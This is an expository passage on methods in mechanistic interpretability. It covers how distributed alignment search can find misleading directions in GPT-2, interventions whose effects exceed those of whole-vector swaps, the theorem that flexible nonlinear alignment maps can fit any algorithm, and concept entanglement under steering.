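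The same thing happened in GPT-2 Small on *indirect object identification*. After "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a drink to", the right continuation is "Mary". Earlier work had found that certain attention heads signal which position the repeated name occupies, and that later heads use the signal to pick the other name. The MLP layer between them seemed to contribute little. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless used DAS to search for a direction for name position in that layer, and also in the residual stream, where the signal does travel:

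| What they swapped | Drop in preference for the right name | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP layer | 47% | 4% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 14% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 124% | 55% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 141% | 75% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 128% | 63% |

(A drop above 100% means that the model came to prefer the wrong name on average. For the residual stream, "disconnected" means invisible to the three main heads that use the signal.)

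In the MLP layer, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself. In the residual stream, removing that part made little difference, and Makelov and colleagues accept the direction as faithful to the model's computation. Overfitting does not explain the MLP result, because they tested on new names, objects and sentence templates. They also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random ones. MLP layers have many dimensions that are disconnected from the output, at least 2,304 per layer in GPT-2 Small, because each layer compresses 3,072 neurons into 768 outputs.

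The toy network also shows that the diagnosis can depend on the basis. Makelov and colleagues note that after a suitable rotation of the hidden layer, the misleading direction takes the role of the third neuron, and the other two axes become the new disconnected and dormant directions. In a purely linear layer, then, only the choice of axes determines which route is real and which is an illusion. They argue that real transformers differ, because a similar change of coordinates would have to mix the activity of separate components, such as an MLP layer and the residual stream.

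Wu and colleagues, some of whom helped develop DAS, disputed the interpretation in 2024. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026), Wu's group replied that such effects can still be meaningful, and that well-supported cases would be evidence of latent causal structure in the network. On that view, the swap shows something the network could do, but not that the network does it on normal inputs, which a claim about use requires.

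### When a part has more effect than the whole

In GPT-2's residual stream, one direction changed the output more than the entire vector that contains it. Tanyel and Ayvaz explain how this can happen. Let $\Delta=h_s-h_b$ be the difference between the two activation vectors, and let $g$ be the gradient, which describes how the output responds to small changes in each coordinate. They take it at the midpoint between the two vectors. To first order, swapping along a direction $d$ of length 1 changes the output by

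$$e(d)=(g\cdot d)(d\cdot\Delta)$$

Summing this effect over any complete set of perpendicular directions gives $g\cdot\Delta$, the effect of swapping the whole vector. Swapping one part can therefore have a larger effect than swapping the whole vector only if the remaining parts together move the output in the opposite direction.

For example, let $\Delta=(1,0)$ and $g=(1,1)$. The whole swap changes the output by 1. Swapping only along the direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $g$ changes it by 1.21, and swapping only along the perpendicular direction changes it by −0.21. The halfway swap has a larger effect than the whole swap because it also moves the activity along the second coordinate, where the two inputs don't differ.

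More generally, if the angle between $\Delta$ and $g$ is $\theta$, swapping along the best direction has $\tfrac12(1+1/\cos\theta)$ times the effect of swapping the whole vector. In the last activation vector before the output, on tasks with two possible answers, the median angle was 79.7 degrees, which gives a ratio of about 3.3. DAS tends to select such directions because it usually trains with cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the model becomes more confident in the source's answer.

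Tanyel and Ayvaz use the swap of the whole vector as the reference, because it involves no training and transfers only what the network computed. They measured DAS against it on 90 tasks in 14 language models with up to 32 billion parameters:

- **Just before the output,** DAS exceeded the whole swap in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of task and model. Its median effect in each model was 1.64 to 3.00 times as large. With a loss that aimed at the whole swap's effect instead, the median deviation was only 3%.
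- **Inside the six smallest models,** DAS exceeded the whole swap at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. At 4,300 sites it changed the output although the whole swap, even when combined with a swap elsewhere in the layer, had no significant positive effect. Most of those changes were small.

Many of the learned directions inside the models worked by altering attention. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held later attention patterns fixed, 58% of the total excess disappeared, but the whole swap kept 90% of its effect.

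DAS can have a larger effect than swapping the whole vector without the excess being spurious. The vector might also contain a second variable that pushes the output the other way, and DAS might leave that variable out. Tanyel and Ayvaz checked this for grammatical number, where the original sentence pairs changed both the noun and whether it was plural. When the pairs changed only the number, DAS still exceeded the whole swap in all 84 cases, by about the same margin as before, so a conflicting effect of the noun was not the cause.

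The finding matters for benchmarks such as CausalGym, which scores methods by how much their swaps change the output. The median score of DAS on CausalGym was two to three times that of the whole swap. A method can rank first because it was trained to produce large effects, even if it has not located the variable any better.

However, a normal-sized effect doesn't prove that a direction is genuine. In Makelov and colleagues' toy network, the misleading direction has exactly the same effect as the whole swap, so the comparison would miss it. Conversely, the residual-stream direction they validated has a larger effect than the whole swap. The whole swap measures how much of an effect the network itself produces at a site, but it can't identify which directions carry the variable, because copying the whole vector gives the same result in every basis.

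### Any algorithm can fit if the map is flexible enough

DAS restricts the alignment map to orthogonal maps, but the definition of causal abstraction does not. Sutter and colleagues prove that without some restriction, the definition excludes almost nothing. For any algorithm and any network, an alignment map exists that makes the algorithm a perfect abstraction of the network under swaps between inputs, given five assumptions:

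1. The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
2. Different inputs produce different activity in every layer.
3. In every layer, some activity exists that would produce each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task.

Intuitively, activity that differs for every input identifies the input, so a sufficiently complicated map can compute the value of each of the algorithm's variables from it. After a swap, the map can then produce activity that makes the later layers give the required answer, so the map does the computation that the researcher wanted to find in the network.

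The theorem shows only that such maps exist, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn them, using reversible neural networks. They first used the task with two pairs of objects and a network with three layers of 16 neurons. With linear maps, accuracy for the algorithm that computes both relations fell sharply in the third layer, which might suggest that this layer no longer encodes the variables. With nonlinear maps, the drop disappeared. With the most flexible map, accuracy exceeded 80% even before the network was trained.

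They then studied indirect object identification in Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the two names appear in the same order in both halves of the sentence. With nonlinear maps, interchange-intervention accuracy was 100% in randomly initialised models of every size. The theorem does not cover this case, because a random model does not solve the task. The algorithm could also be aligned to the two smallest models, which never learned the task even with full training. A DAS study with such a flexible map would therefore fail an untrained-network control completely.

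Linear maps gave more plausible results. In the largest model, which began to learn the task at around step 3,000 of training, the maps' accuracy roughly followed the model's performance and came close to 100% only at the end. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they may also supply part of the solution.

### What the linearity assumption contributes

A circuit from Geiger and colleagues shows what the restriction to linear maps rules out. It solves the two-pair task but stores $a$ and the final answer instead of $a$ and $b$. When $a$ and $b$ are coded as 1 or −1, the answer is their product, so the stored activity is $(a,\ ab)$. The output copies the second entry, and nothing uses the first.

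A nonlinear map can recover $b$ by multiplying the two entries, so an experimenter can treat the circuit as if it stored $a$ and $b$. Swapping in a new value $a'$ then changes the activity to $(a',\ a'b)$, and the output changes exactly as the algorithm predicts. The test would suggest that the circuit uses its stored value of $a$, although it never does. No swap along a single direction can produce this result for every pair of inputs, because the change needed in the second entry depends on $b$ as well as $a$.

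So when DAS finds an algorithm in a trained network, the conclusion rests partly on the assumption that networks store variables linearly. The swaps can't confirm this assumption, because the researcher imposed it before running them. It may also be wrong. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that store sequences in a clearly nonlinear way, though they knew of no causal variable with a nonlinear code in a pretrained large language model. Linear maps may miss variables that the network uses, while unrestricted maps find whatever the researcher is looking for. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Probing researchers face the same trade-off when they choose how flexible a decoder should be.

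Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but not the conclusion that causal abstraction is empty. They keep a permissive definition, under which a network can implement many algorithms at once, and argue that only some of these explain its behaviour. A good explanation should predict what the network does in new situations. If a child compares pairs of shapes and pairs of faces by the algorithm above, the same algorithm should work for pairs of arrows. A map that follows how the network stores information should extend to arrows, but there is no reason to expect this of a contrived map. On this view, linearity is a reasonable default to the extent that it helps prediction.

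One of Sutter and colleagues' own experiments supports this reply. In indirect object identification, the nonlinear map's accuracy was low on test sentences with names that had not occurred in training. Geiger and colleagues also say that reversible networks could not learn the required maps, but this was true for only one algorithm, which copies the first object. Accuracy for that algorithm stayed near 50% with every kind of map. The networks easily learned maps for the other algorithms.

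Generalisation to new inputs is a better criterion than accuracy on familiar ones, much as held-out conditions are a better test of a decoder's format. But generalisation is not sufficient, because the misleading direction in GPT-2's MLP layer kept its effect with new names and templates. A researcher who relied on generalisation alone would have accepted that direction.

### Changing one concept without changing others

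A swap should also leave other variables unchanged. Interchange-intervention accuracy tests this only for variables that affect the algorithm's answer. In the worked example, disturbing $b$ would have produced errors, but the swap could have altered the network's information about the objects' colour without lowering the accuracy.

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) examined such side effects in *From Isolation to Entanglement*. They generated sentences that varied in four known concepts (voice, tense, sentiment and subject area), then trained linear probes and several kinds of sparse autoencoder on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They could also make two concepts, such as positive sentiment and science, occur together more often in the training data.

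The concepts looked well separated when measured by correlation. Most autoencoder features tracked only one concept, but each concept was spread over many features. A probe typically needed about ten features to reach its best accuracy. Linear probes identified the concepts better than the autoencoders did unless the correlation between concepts in the training data exceeded about 0.9.

Mueller and colleagues then *steered* the models, setting a feature's activity directly instead of copying it from another input. Changing the feature most closely tied to one concept often changed several other concepts in the model's later processing. This happened even though changing one feature made little difference to the effect of changing another. Features can thus occupy separate directions and each track a single concept without letting a researcher control the concepts separately.
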